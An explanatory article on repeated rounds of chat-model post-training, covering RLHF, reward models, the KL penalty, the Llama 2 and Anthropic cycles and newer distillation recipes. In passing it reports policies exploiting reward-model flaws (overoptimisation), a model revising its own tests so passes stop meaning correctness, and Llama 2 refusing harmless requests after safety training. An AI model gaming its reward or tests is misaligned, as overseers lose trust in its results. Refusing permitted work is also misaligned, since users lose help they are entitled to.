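# Repeated rounds of tuning and evaluation in building a chat model: what they gain and what over-tuning costs

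## Why is a chat model tuned in repeated rounds?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all the training after that, turns the base model into an assistant.

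Developers usually put a chat model through more than one round of post-training. In each round, they collect new tasks or feedback on the model's answers, train a new version and evaluate it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on post-training at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), or RLHF Book for short, that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds.

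### One prompt through the pipeline

In an example from Lambert's book, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A base model treats those words as the opening of a document and continues it, perhaps with the rest of a forum post. Lambert also shows a real base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida and some calendar trivia. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch, since pre-training fits the model to the statistics of text, while the user wants help with something.

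Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first repair. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but only the words of the answer count. After SFT, it replies to the panicking user instead of continuing the post. But somebody has to supply the good answers, and for a joke or a comforting reply it is hard even to define "good". Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course that comparing is easier, since people can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it themselves.

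The next step is a comparison. At this stage the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers sample two answers from it. One briskly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick practice run, then rest. An annotator picks the second, and that choice is the label. The pair and its label form one item of preference data. The label only ranks the two answers against each other, so it can be right even if both are poor.

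Many thousands of such labels go into training a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. If the warmer answer scores one point higher, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368, so the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer it about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels in the training data as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the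 answer that the annotator chose. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

Then comes the policy update. The policy writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The standard objective has two parts:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

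The reward term pulls the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. KL divergence measures the size of that move. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference), and its unit is the nat. An answer that is 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes about one nat. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model, even where moving further would raise the reward.

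The KL penalty can be very small in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an account of Anthropic's early work, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its coefficient at 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than about 0.1 points, and they suspected they could have done without it.

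The whole procedure, from human comparisons to reward model to policy update, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Ways to carry out the update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for tuning a chat model. It samples answers from the current policy, adjusts their probabilities slightly and samples again, so later answers reflect earlier adjustments.

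Rejection sampling is cruder than PPO. It draws several answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on it, much as SFT would on a human-written answer. All the samples come from the policy at the start of the round, so they don't reflect any improvement from fine-tuning until the next round. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), on a chat model that went through five RLHF versions, notes that repeated rounds make this difference from PPO less pronounced.

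Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. In a 2024 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert attributed the choice of algorithm mostly to engineering simplicity. He wrote that DPO is easier to scale up, while PPO-style methods can ultimately achieve better results.

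A verifiable reward replaces the learned score with an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs code against its tests. The reinforcement learning works as before. But no program can check whether a reply has calmed a nervous speaker, so developers still need preferences for much of what a chat model does.

### Why one pass is not enough

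Suppose the annotators kept choosing the warmer reply and the reward model learned to score warmth highly. After the policy update, the new policy writes warmly almost every time. Two answers sampled for the panicking user are now both kind, but one is also gushing. The reward model's training data included no comparisons like this. It contained pairs in which a warm reply beat a brisk one, and extending that pattern would favour the gushing one.

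A chat model is tuned in repeated rounds partly because of distribution shift. The reward model learns from the old policy's answers, but the update is meant to change how the policy writes. The better the update works, the less the new answers resemble any that annotators judged. Developers therefore sample answers from the new policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model and update the policy again. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for language models, describes a variant that keeps collecting samples and periodically retrains the reward model.

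Meta has since published direct measurements of how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the repeated tuning of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained four successive reward models, each on all the preference data up to a certain date, and tested each one on the same four batches of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the answer that annotators preferred, where guessing would score 50.

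| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October 2024 batch | November 2024 batch | December 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.2% on a batch gathered less than four weeks later. Retraining with the new batch brought accuracy back to 72.1%, with almost no loss on the old data. These comparisons came from existing conversations. When annotators chatted with the characters live, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch but close to chance on the three later ones, between 50% and 51.3%.

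The table does not isolate the policy as the cause, because the product also changed over those months and people may have started asking for different things. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) is closer to a controlled test. It compares reward models that learned from the answers of a weaker model, of a stronger model, and of Qwen3-1.7B, the small model in training. All of them got better at judging the kind of answer they had learned from, but those that learned from another model's answers, even the stronger model's, brought no improvement on the final task. So it seems to matter whose answers the annotators or graders compare, as well as how good those answers are. Lambert makes the same recommendation in the RLHF Book, though he adds that the need for such data "is not well documented".

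Later rounds also provide comparisons between better answers. Bai and colleagues found their reward models least reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of training examples there, because early policies rarely write excellent answers and annotators therefore rarely get to compare two of them. To get more, they used the best policy so far to write the answers for the next batch of comparisons. Predicting which answer annotators will prefer also gets harder as the answers improve. The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs from rejection sampling and 67% of pairs from the latest policies.

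The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two purposes for it, one of which is to keep the policy from producing answers too different from those the reward model saw in training. But a policy held very close to its starting point can improve only a little. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared tuning the penalty's weight, β, with retraining the reward model during PPO, in a simulation where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Careful tuning of β raised the gold score that PPO reached. Retraining the reward model, with a correction for the shift in the policy's answers, raised the score further and gained more reward for a given KL divergence.

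The same experiments show that the KL constraint becomes weaker overall if each round measures divergence from the previous round's model instead of the original one. Each round may move the model only a short distance, but nothing in the objective limits its total distance from the original.

The theoretical paper *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two ways that more preference data can help. Extra comparisons of the existing kind help the reward model fit the answers it trains on, while comparisons closer to what the current policy writes reduce the mismatch between training and use. The paper does not show how a developer should divide a labelling budget between the two.

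Some researchers now want to shorten each round to a single training step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method in which the current policy writes a group of answers, the reward model updates itself on the clearer cases, and the updated reward model then scores the policy. This keeps the reward model current as the policy changes, but the reward model is trained on its own ratings, so the updates add no new human judgement.

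Verifiable rewards mostly avoid this problem, because the right answer to a sum is right whichever policy writes it. But if the check is faulty, a policy may learn to exploit the fault.

### Deliveries and trial runs

In Interconnects, Lambert called repeated preference rounds "likely mostly a practicality", because annotation companies deliver their data in batches and small training runs lower the risk of a bad final model. It is better to check progress along the way than to wait for all the data before starting.

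According to The RLHF Book, a smaller contract for labeled data, at around $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. In the first weeks, the developer and the annotation company settle what they want from the labels, and the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of those early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improving the model. If the team didn't train on the data until the end, it would discover any flaw in its instructions only after paying for every label.

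"Mostly" looks too strong given Meta's later measurements. If label deliveries were the only reason for repeated rounds, a developer who received all the labels on the first day could train once and stop, and the September reward model shows the problem with doing so. The two explanations are compatible in practice, because a weekly delivery is also a chance to have annotators compare the latest version's answers.

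### Too much of a good score

Even with fresh labels, the method still has a basic weakness, because it uses a score as a proxy for what people want. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the popular wording of Goodhart's law, which states the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In RLHF, the reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the standard it is meant to stand for, such as the judgement of careful annotators, is the gold reward. Overoptimisation means training past the point where raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this turning point. Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy can still score highly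 on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks quality.

Over-tuning is broader than overoptimisation. It happens when further tuning improves the measured target but makes other wanted properties worse, even though the target itself may be sound. If replies to the panicking user keep getting gushier and the reward model keeps scoring them higher while annotators like them less, that is overoptimisation. A model can also be over-tuned without overoptimisation, for example when annotators do prefer each new version's replies but the model gets worse at arithmetic. Another batch of comparisons can reveal the gushing, because annotators will mark it down, but someone has to test arithmetic separately to find that decline.

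## How did the first published cycles work?

Anthropic and Meta were the first large developers to describe their tuning rounds in enough detail to follow. Anthropic described a weekly cycle in 2022, and in 2023 Meta described the five RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, the conversational form of Llama 2. Current recipes have more stages, but these accounts are still useful because they record what went wrong between rounds as well as the final scores.

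### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's main model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Crowdworkers chatted with it about any text-based task. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate "red-teaming" conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic selected the workers mainly by spot-checking their writing. It later found that their choices matched those of its own researchers only about 63% of the time.

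*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the resulting data into three sets according to which model wrote the answers.

| Data set | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model choosing the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
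| Online | A succession of RLHF-tuned models | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic had trained the starting model to answer as it would with a set of exemplary conversations in its prompt, but without needing them there. This training took the place of SFT on human-written answers.

The weekly rounds produced the third set over about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the team added their choices to all the earlier data before training again. Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch each time, although it called the process "online", a word that usually describes a single model that keeps learning as data arrives. Because of the retraining, a bad policy could affect the next one only through the comparisons it had helped to generate.

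RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, and a reward model learns very little from comparing two near-identical answers. Anthropic therefore deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. This kept the answers more varied and meant that the crowdworkers were also comparing model versions.

To rank the versions, Bai and colleagues used Elo scores, the rating system from chess. A worker talked to two models at once, each model wrote one answer per turn, and every choice counted as a win for one of them. The gap between two Elo scores then gives the expected share of wins:

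share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. One point on the reward model's scale equals about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to the 73% win rate in the earlier example of the warm and brisk replies.

### Was it the fresh data?

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online model to one that Anthropic had trained only on the first two data sets, which it called the static data. But as Bai and colleagues explained, the comparison was not a fair test of weekly rounds, because the online model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Its PPO run made more passes over each sample, and its reward model could process conversations twice as long.

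So the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. One policy learned from the base set of about 44,000 comparisons, and the other from a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each of the three sets. All other settings were identical. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the larger data set and better settings cannot fully explain the earlier preference.

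The experiment does not show how much the weekly updating itself contributed. Only a third of the mixture came from the RLHF-tuned models, and another third came from rejection sampling, which needs no policy update. The evidence is stronger that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between the starting model's answers. Anthropic also did not hold its pool of crowdworkers fixed and thought that their quality had probably improved during the project, so the later labels could have been better for reasons unrelated to the models.

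*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Standard methods can find the best policy from a fixed set of comparisons only if that set covers the whole range of possible answers, which is exponentially large. In the paper's analysis, collecting new feedback during training can help because the policy can explore answers that the existing data does not cover. The proofs assume a simplified reward function, so they support Anthropic's finding of a gain but cannot be used to predict its size.

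Anthropic's rounds also showed that a reward model can overstate progress. During training, the reward model predicted much larger Elo gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap came from the prompts. In training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the live test the competing models had also written all the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the live conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human result.

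They suggested two causes for the rest. One is that score gaps may not be additive. If model A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the formula gives A a four-point lead over C and a 98% win rate, but people's preferences may not match that prediction. The other is that the reward model overrated some of the answers the policy had learned to give.

### Meta's labels and its two reward models

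Meta began Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on public instruction data. It then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller collection from its own annotation vendors, and stopped at 27,540 examples. The team compared 180 human-written examples with the resulting model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good, so it decided to put more of its annotation effort into having people compare model answers.

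The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The batches totaled 1,418,091 comparisons, 45% of them in the last three. On the day of the release, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that preference data on this scale would cost about $25 million at market rates.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two different variants of the model, sampled with varying randomness. Like Anthropic's mixed snapshots, this kept the pairs from becoming too alike. The annotator also recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. As the models improved, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply, so later comparisons often carried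 a weaker signal than earlier ones.

*Llama 2* cites distribution shift as the reason for collecting new comparisons before each version but does not show how far accuracy fell. In Meta's later work on AI characters, Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility of old and new batches to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged. A team that rewrites its guidelines between rounds may find it harder to pool its labels.

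Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model has trouble learning both. Two examples from *Llama 2*, scored from 0 to 1, show how the two goals can conflict. A full explanation of how Ponzi schemes work and how their organisers set them up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

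Neither reward model was very accurate overall. On Meta's own test comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. But those averages include many pairs of answers that annotators could barely tell apart. When annotators marked one answer as significantly better, agreement rose to 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety. Accuracy was still rising as new batches of labels arrived, which gave Meta a reason to keep buying them.

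### From V1 to V5

Meta named the successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four it used only rejection sampling, and a round went roughly like this:

1. Collect new comparisons on answers from the latest models, and retrain the reward models on everything gathered so far.
2. Have the most recent 70-billion-parameter model write a number of answers to each training prompt.
3. Score the answers with the best reward model available and keep the top one for each prompt.
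4. Go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the selected answers to make the next version.

Meta finished sampling before it began to fine-tune, according to a comment under an article by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The commenter cited correspondence with the Llama 2 team. Only the largest Llama 2-Chat model produced answers this way, and the smaller versions learned from its selected answers.

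The method depends on variety, because choosing the best answer to a prompt gains little if all the answers are about equally good. Meta tracked the gap between the best and median scores, which widened as it drew more answers. It also had to readjust the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, because RLHF changed the best value. For an RLHF-tuned version, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers per prompt.

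Meta also used the time between versions to fix specific faults. The early RLHF models stopped following standing instructions after a few turns. A model told at the start to play a certain character did so in the second turn of the conversation, but only 10% of the time by the fourth and never by the sixth. After V3, Meta added a method called Ghost Attention to fix this. The team attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest model write replies. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the final reply. This trained the model to respond as though the instruction were repeated in every message. In Meta's test of hobbies and public figures, the fine-tuned model followed the instruction 100% of the time for up to 20 turns.

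Meta introduced PPO with V5, first making a rejection-sampling version as before and then running PPO on it. PPO needed a single reward, so Meta combined its two reward models. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The Ponzi explanation would get 0.21 if its prompt was tagged and 0.98 if it was not, so the tagging mattered a great deal. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

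Meta rescaled the combined score and subtracted a KL penalty, with β set to 0.005 for the 70-billion-parameter model. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds on that model, for a total of about 18 to 37 hours. The team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

### How V3 lost its rhymes

V3 was better than V2 on Meta's general measures but worse at writing rhyming poems, which the team noticed by reading the model's answers. At that point, the team was fine-tuning each version only on answers from the version immediately before it.

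*Llama 2* describes the episode as forgetting and leaves the exact cause to further research. Forgetting usually means that new training overwrites something in a network's weights. But if Meta restarted V3 from the base model, as it describes, V3 had no tuned weights from V2 to overwrite. The loss more likely came through the training examples, since each version learned only from answers that the reward model selected from the previous version's output. If V2 rhymed well less often than V1, or if the reward model preferred answers with other strengths, V3 would have seen few good rhymes, and V1's better ones were no longer among its examples.

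From then on, Meta trained each new version on the best answers from all earlier versions, including those used to train V1 and V2. *Llama 2* reports that this considerably improved performance and addressed the problem, but it gives no figures. It doesn't report a rhyming score for V2, V3 or V4, or compare two otherwise identical versions trained with and without the older answers. The fix is plausible and required little extra work, since the older answers already existed, but the evidence for it is the team's own judgement.

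The loss of rhyming ability is a case of over-tuning. Anthropic's cycle was less exposed to this fault because PPO does not rely on a stored set of answers from the previous version. Both companies kept all their old comparisons for training the reward models, but until V4 Meta did not keep all the old answers for training the policy.

### The checks between versions

Human evaluation was too slow and expensive to use on every candidate, so within each round Meta chose between candidates by their scores from the latest reward models and saved human ratings for major versions. To check the reward scores, it had three annotators rate a set of answers on a seven-point scale. Answers with higher human ratings also tended to get higher reward scores.

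That result could stop being true once Meta had trained several versions to raise the score. The team cited Goodhart's law and, to guard against this, also scored its models with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of public preference data. A rising main score alongside a falling second score would have been a warning. Meta saw no such divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

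This is only partly reassuring. Meta's main reward models had also learned partly from public preference data, so the second one was probably not fully independent, and two reward models can make the same mistakes. *Llama 2* also did not freeze a reward model to test the suggestion about repeated updates. Later researchers built simulations to test this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, replaces the annotators with a much larger reward model, so the true score is known in every round.

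The last check took almost no extra work. When annotators began the next batch, Meta drew answers from both the new version and the previous one, so the comparisons that would train the next reward model also showed whether people preferred the new version. The prompts were new each time, which made it hard for a model to look good just by fitting an old test set. But annotators could catch only the faults that their own prompts brought out, so a loss of rhyming would show up only if enough of them asked for poems.

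For safety, Meta also ran repeated red-teaming exercises with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several exercises, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew an answer breaking Meta's rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On average, each new candidate model resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise. Meta fed the successful attacks back into training, so the 90% figure partly measures how well the model learned from known examples. The heavier safety training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

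### Three scores against ChatGPT

*Llama 2* compares the chat model with ChatGPT in three ways, and the results look quite different.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 584 for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety | Over 50% on both from V3 onwards |
| GPT-4 | The same | Over 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters, three per pair | About 4,000, for helpfulness | 36% wins and 31.5% ties for the final 70-billion-parameter model |

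The first row is the weakest evidence of quality, because Meta had trained every version to score well with these same reward models. *Llama 2* says that they may favour Meta's own model. The team therefore also had GPT-4, which had not been used in the training, judge the answers. They randomly swapped the order of the two answers so that neither model gained from its position. GPT-4 still put the latest version ahead, but by a smaller margin than Meta's reward models did.

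Much of the gap between the human figure of 36% and GPT-4's 60% comes from how *Llama 2* treats ties. It leaves them out of the GPT-4 figure, dividing wins by wins plus losses, but keeps the human raters' "about the same" answers in the total. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the human comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Without ties, its human win rate is 36 / (36 + 32.5), or about 53%, which is a narrow lead over ChatGPT but still well below the 60% from GPT-4.

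The remaining gap has several possible sources. The human raters judged a different and larger set of prompts, more than half of which were multi-turn conversations and none of which were coding or reasoning tasks. They made a single judgment about which reply was more helpful while also being safe and honest, whereas the automated results treat helpfulness and safety separately. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and least when two models were closely matched, as these two were. On factual questions that both models answered correctly, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style.

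The human evaluation result also depended heavily on the system prompt. Meta gave both models the same one, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. When Meta repeated the test without giving ChatGPT that instruction, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. The eight-point rise is large compared with the narrow lead in the main test.

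Averaging the three figures or treating them as a record of progress would be a mistake, because the judges, prompts and treatment of ties all differ. Only the automated judges scored the successive versions. Meta published human ratings against ChatGPT only for the finished models, so those ratings don't show how much people thought V4 improved on V3, or what PPO added at the end.

Meta released the finished chat model, so outsiders could test it, but they could not repeat the rounds of tuning that produced it. Interconnects noted at the time that Meta had released neither the reward models nor the preference data. Anthropic did publish its helpfulness comparisons, but Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

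## How are the rounds organised now?

Developers still train a chat model, evaluate it and train it again, but since Llama 2, programs and other models have taken over much of the judging that annotators used to do. By 2026, several developers were also training a specialist model for each skill and then combining these models into one.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta put Llama 3 (2024) through six rounds, each of which went roughly like this:

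1. Annotators compared answers much as they had for Llama 2, but could now also edit the better one to improve it.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data gathered so far.
3. Meta ran rejection sampling, usually with the best model from the previous round writing 10 to 30 answers to each prompt.
4. Meta ran SFT on the selected answers, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a little human-written data.
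5. It then ran DPO on preference pairs, mostly from the latest batches, whose answers were closest to the current model's own.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and gave better results.

Other developers used similar numbers of rounds at the time. Interconnects counted four for NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B, after two earlier rounds of SFT. It also quoted a member of the Llama 3 team as saying that such a simple loop let people work separately on coding, maths and other skills and feed their data into it. For coding, Meta trained a separate expert model and added its answers to the main model's training data.

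Training Meta's largest model on code it had written itself did not help and could even do harm. So Meta had the model write solutions, ran them through automatic checks and tests, and returned any errors for the model to fix. This produced about a million coding dialogues, and Meta kept only those that passed. The model also wrote the tests and could revise them, so a pass did not guarantee a correct program.

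### Alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Meta used its automatic checks to filter training examples. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used such checks as the reward for large-scale reinforcement learning. It first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, from a base model with no SFT. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

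For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. It began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Next came a second stage of SFT, on examples obtained by rejection sampling from the resulting model and on material covering writing and other general skills. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts the combined set at about 800,000 examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts.

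In the first of its two reinforcement learning stages, DeepSeek rewarded the model using only fixed rules, which checked the answer, the format and whether the model kept to one language. In the final stage, it added reward models trained on preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Adding the reward models late limited how long the model had to learn to exploit their scores.

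R1 went through this sequence once. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, turned a similar sequence into a loop for Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. As the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it, the team started with a small set of rather poor reasoning examples, obtained by showing the base model a few hand-written ones. It used them for SFT and then ran reinforcement learning. After that, each round had the same steps:

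1. Collect new, harder prompts and have the latest reinforcement-learned model answer them.
2. Keep the answers that the automatic checks mark as correct.
3. Filter out endless repetition, overthinking and other bad habits.
4. Add the remaining answers to the SFT data, train a new SFT model and run reinforcement learning from there.

ByteDance did this because a better SFT model led to a better final model. It completed four rounds and reports consistent improvement, though the fourth round may not have helped as much as the first.

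This loop was limited by the supply of fresh problems of the right difficulty, rather than by fresh comparisons from annotators as Llama 2's was. For its visual maths and science questions, ByteDance had the SFT model try each one 16 times and discarded those it never solved or solved more than 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning gains nothing from a question the model always answers correctly, so fewer questions remain useful as the model improves. ByteDance planned to continue until it had run out of prompts and the scores had stopped rising.

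### Many specialists, one student

As developers added more skills, training them all together became harder. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest model of that generation, explains that each skill gets only a small part of every training batch, which weakens the signal for all of them. If developers train the skills one after another instead, later stages can undo earlier ones.

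Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, published a different approach in January 2026 in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The basic recipe has three stages:

1. **Shared start.** Run SFT on a broad set of examples to produce one general model.
2. **Specialists.** Make several copies of that model and train each with reinforcement learning on one area, such as maths, coding or search, using whatever reward suits that area.
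3. **Distillation.** Return to the general model, now called the student, and train it to behave like the relevant specialist, or teacher, on each kind of prompt.

The name for the last stage is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student writes the answers itself. Given a maths problem, it writes a solution, and the maths teacher reads that solution without writing one of its own. For every token, meaning a word or part of a word, the teacher gives the probability that it would have chosen the same one. Training then uses this number as the reward for the token:

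reward = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives it 10%, the reward is ln(0.2), or about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the reward is about +0.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The reward averaged over the student's answers, with its sign reversed, is the KL divergence between student and teacher. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same measure to limit how far a policy changes, whereas here it is used to move the student towards a specialist teacher.

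Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, so a wrong solution of 5,000 tokens gets a single low score. Distillation gives feedback on every token, including the student's own mistakes. SFT on the teacher's answers would not address those mistakes, since the teacher rarely makes them.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of ways to combine skills. The researchers trained specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering from one SFT model with 30 billion parameters. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches the SFT model and 1 matches the specialists.

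| Way of combining the skills | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three skills at once | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less secure than it looks. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from software engineering, where distillation scored 50.4% and mixed training 48.8%. That is a gap of eight tasks on a 500-task benchmark, and the team ran each task only once. The evidence against training skills in sequence is stronger, because maths accuracy visibly fell while the model learned software engineering.

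Ma and colleagues also describe distillation as far more efficient, because the student came close to its teachers' performance in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples, compared with 150,000 or more for mixed training. But that count excludes the samples used to train the specialist teachers, 150,000 to 175,000 each. The advantage is mostly that teams can work on their specialists at the same time, and if one run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

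Using a stronger teacher does not always improve the student. When the researchers replaced their maths specialist with a much larger model from the same Qwen3 family, the student's score on a 2025 maths competition fell from 51% to 46%, about where it had been before distillation. With another version of the training formula, it fell to below 1%. The larger model had learned to write differently, so it gave low probabilities to much of the student's text and provided little useful guidance.

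NVIDIA had a milder form of this problem, because its teams had trained some teachers on their own SFT data. It therefore gave the student a short "warm-up" of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation. On GDPval, a benchmark of office work, the student started at 28.9 and reached 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without it. The teacher scored 49.5.

### What became of the round?

Developers have already adapted the recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten specialists completely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek gave each specialist its own SFT from the base model instead of starting them all from a shared SFT model. It also stopped using reward models that output a single score. For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning also trains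 its judging. DeepSeek says this needs very few human annotations, but the judge and the policy can then share blind spots.

NVIDIA kept a mixed reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra and then distilled twice. The team trained some new teachers starting from the first distilled model, then distilled these and the earlier teachers into the final model. One cycle of training specialist teachers and distilling them into a single model is the closest equivalent to a Llama 2 round. Xiaomi proposes the same cycle in its report but leaves running it at scale for future work.

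The older kind of round is still used to train the specialists. NVIDIA's chat teacher went through several passes of RLHF. After each one, the team tested the model on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and put together data to fix them. The reward model can follow written principles, so the team could change what it rewarded between passes without training a new one. But NVIDIA had to build a larger reward model because more capable policies increasingly exploited the flaws of smaller ones.

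Distillation can teach the student only about answers it already sometimes writes. In NVIDIA's results, it closed 90% of the gap to the teacher on a customer-service benchmark but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA's explanation is that the reasoning teacher had learned new approaches from extra data, and the student hardly ever tried them.

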